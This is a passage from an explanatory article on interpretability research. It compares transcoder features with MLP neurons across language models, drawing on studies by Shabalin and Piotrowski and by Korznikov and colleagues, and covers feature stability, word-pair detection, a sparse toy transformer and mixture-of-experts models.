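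Instability also does not prove that a feature is meaningless. Language models track their position in a line of text, and transcoders represent this with features that each peak at some position. One training run might produce features that peak at characters 20, 30 and 40, and another might produce features that peak at 25, 35 and 45. None of these features would be stable, but both sets would represent position in the line.

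The researchers found further signs that training leaves many features undetermined. In TopK transcoders, the encoder vectors of neuron features ended up unrelated to their random starting directions, while those of other features had a median similarity of 0.48 to theirs. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most of the other features also moved away from their starting directions, unless they were dead. Starting every encoder vector at a neuron's direction instead of a random one raised the share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 from 11% to 92%. The transcoder also reached the same loss sooner and had fewer dead features. If two sets of encoder vectors this different fit the layer about equally well, researchers can't tell from the fit alone which set is closer to the model.

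The Jacobian comparison also suggests that the transcoders' other features add little to the neuron features, which accounted for nearly all of the transcoders' similarity to the MLP. On layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features alone matched the whole transcoder's similarity of about 0.3, while the other features reached only about 0.05.

That low score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum over neurons. Suppose ten neurons with unrelated weights of equal size jointly represent one concept. A feature that captured the concept exactly would have a similarity of $1/\sqrt{10}\approx0.32$ to the Jacobian of those ten neurons, while ten features that copied them one by one would score 1. The test therefore gives low scores to features that do what transcoders were designed to do. It also covers only very small changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not compare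 how the two networks respond when an experimenter removes or amplifies a whole feature.

### What transcoders find that neurons don't

Rare, specific concepts are the clearest case in favour of transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski collected 1,500 common word pairs such as "social security" and "public health". For each pair, they searched the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B for the unit that best detected it, then looked at the text that activated this unit most strongly. That text contained the word pair in 75.6% of cases when the unit came from a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder, and in 0.0% when it was a neuron.

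The neurons do carry the information, since a classifier that combined eight of them detected the word pairs almost perfectly, with an average AUC of about 0.98 to 0.99 depending on the layer. But no single neuron represents a word pair, as superposition predicts. How well a transcoder recovers the pairs depends heavily on its training. For Qwen 3 4B, the rate was 2.6% for an ordinary TopK transcoder and 21.7% for one trained to work at several dictionary sizes at once.

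Transcoder features also compare better with neurons when weaker activations are included. In one test, a language model read ten text excerpts for each of two units and then decided which unit an eleventh excerpt belonged to. When the excerpts came from the strongest activations, the model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features. When they came from the whole range, it did noticeably worse with neurons. A label that fits a neuron's strongest activations may therefore be wrong for most of the others.

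On a prompt about the Russian word for "red", a TopK transcoder picked out what several neurons had in common. Three neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B were active on the word. One responds to "red" but also to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to words that sound alike, such as "red" and "teddy". The transcoder had two features whose strongest examples contained only "red". Their decoder vectors were close to weighted sums of four neurons each, with similarities of 0.85 and 0.78. The Gemma Scope 2 transcoder for the same layer had no such features in its graph, only neuron features, and one of these mixed "red" with "transparent" as the first neuron did.

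Neurons also seem insufficient in early layers. In the first third of the layers, neuron features made up at most a third of the nodes in any transcoder's attribution graphs, and the share mostly fell as the researchers pruned the graphs to the most influential nodes. They suggest that early neurons are more polysemantic, so copying them helps a transcoder less.

The graph scores were mixed. With 10 to 100 active units per token, Gemma Scope 2 transcoders had higher replacement scores than the pruned neurons, which agrees with Ameisen and colleagues. The TopK transcoders did not score higher than the neurons, so the advantage depends on the particular transcoders and does not hold for the method in general.

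In sparse probing of eight models, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a single neuron predicted labels such as topic or sentiment at least as well on average as a single transcoder feature in every model. For Gemma 2 2B, the scores were 0.851 for the neuron and 0.780 for the feature. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* reported the opposite order for the same model, with other tasks and another transcoder. The word pairs show that neurons can score well on a concept that none of them represents, so neither result should count for much.

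### A language model with known units

All these comparisons are limited because nobody knows the true units of Gemma or Llama. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, therefore trained a five-layer language model with known units on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, and a TopK step allows only eight to be active on each token, so the layer has the same form as a transcoder.

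The restriction made the neurons much easier to interpret. A language model that read a description of a neuron was right 87% of the time about whether a text activated it, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss. In 15 of 16 prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to preserve at least 95% of the probability of the model's next word, and 12 were typically enough.

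Korznikov and colleagues then trained a transcoder and an SAE on the third MLP layer, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time. For every true neuron, they found the feature with the most similar output vector. The average similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE, and the transcoder's reconstruction error was 3.8 times lower. The transcoder also did better with other sparsity settings, including some under which it could no longer copy the layer exactly. It outperformed the SAE even though the SAE had the easier task, which is good evidence that imitating a layer's computation reveals more about its units than reconstructing its output does.

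A similarity of 0.709 is still far from full recovery. The transcoder had the right number of features, the right sparsity and an error of only about 1%, yet many of its features differed clearly from the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski saw something similar when they trained a new MLP layer to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B. At the threshold they usually used, a new layer with the same design and width reproduced 72.6% of the original neurons, and one with half the width reproduced only 28.2%. Evidently, many different sets of units can reconstruct a layer's output with a small error.

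The Sparse Transformer also can't show whether transcoders are better than neurons, since its neurons are the right answer by design. In a second experiment, closer to the situation in ordinary models, Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one with 8,192. The dense layer's neurons became polysemantic, each drawing most of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons. Training a transcoder on the dense layer and checking whether it recovers the original 8,192 neurons would directly test whether transcoders can undo superposition, though only in a very small model with simple concepts.

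### Mixture-of-experts models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from dense models with at most 27 billion parameters, while many current models divide their MLP layers into experts. Some evidence suggests that neurons are more useful in these models. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that neurons inside experts are much less polysemantic than those in dense MLP layers. It proposes treating whole experts as interpretable units, because the router sends each expert only a limited range of tokens. In Gemma 4 26B, which has 128 routed experts per layer, single neurons matched the word pairs in 20.1% of cases, compared with almost none in dense models.

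The number of neurons also makes transcoders harder to justify. One layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, so a transcoder with 262,000 features would have room for only about two features per neuron, one for each sign of its activation. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders on a layer of this model, the features matched only 25.6% of the neurons, or 44.0% when training started from the neurons' directions. They recommend at least four features per neuron, which would mean more than 526,000 for this layer. For practical purposes, they advise against using transcoders on such models.

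That advice is based on one layer of one model. Their attribution graphs for Gemma 4 26B covered only 23 short prompts. Among the routed experts, one or two usually had most of the influence on the output, which would make the circuits easier to read. But in most layers, more than half of the total influence came from the shared expert, which processes every token, and its neurons are largely polysemantic.
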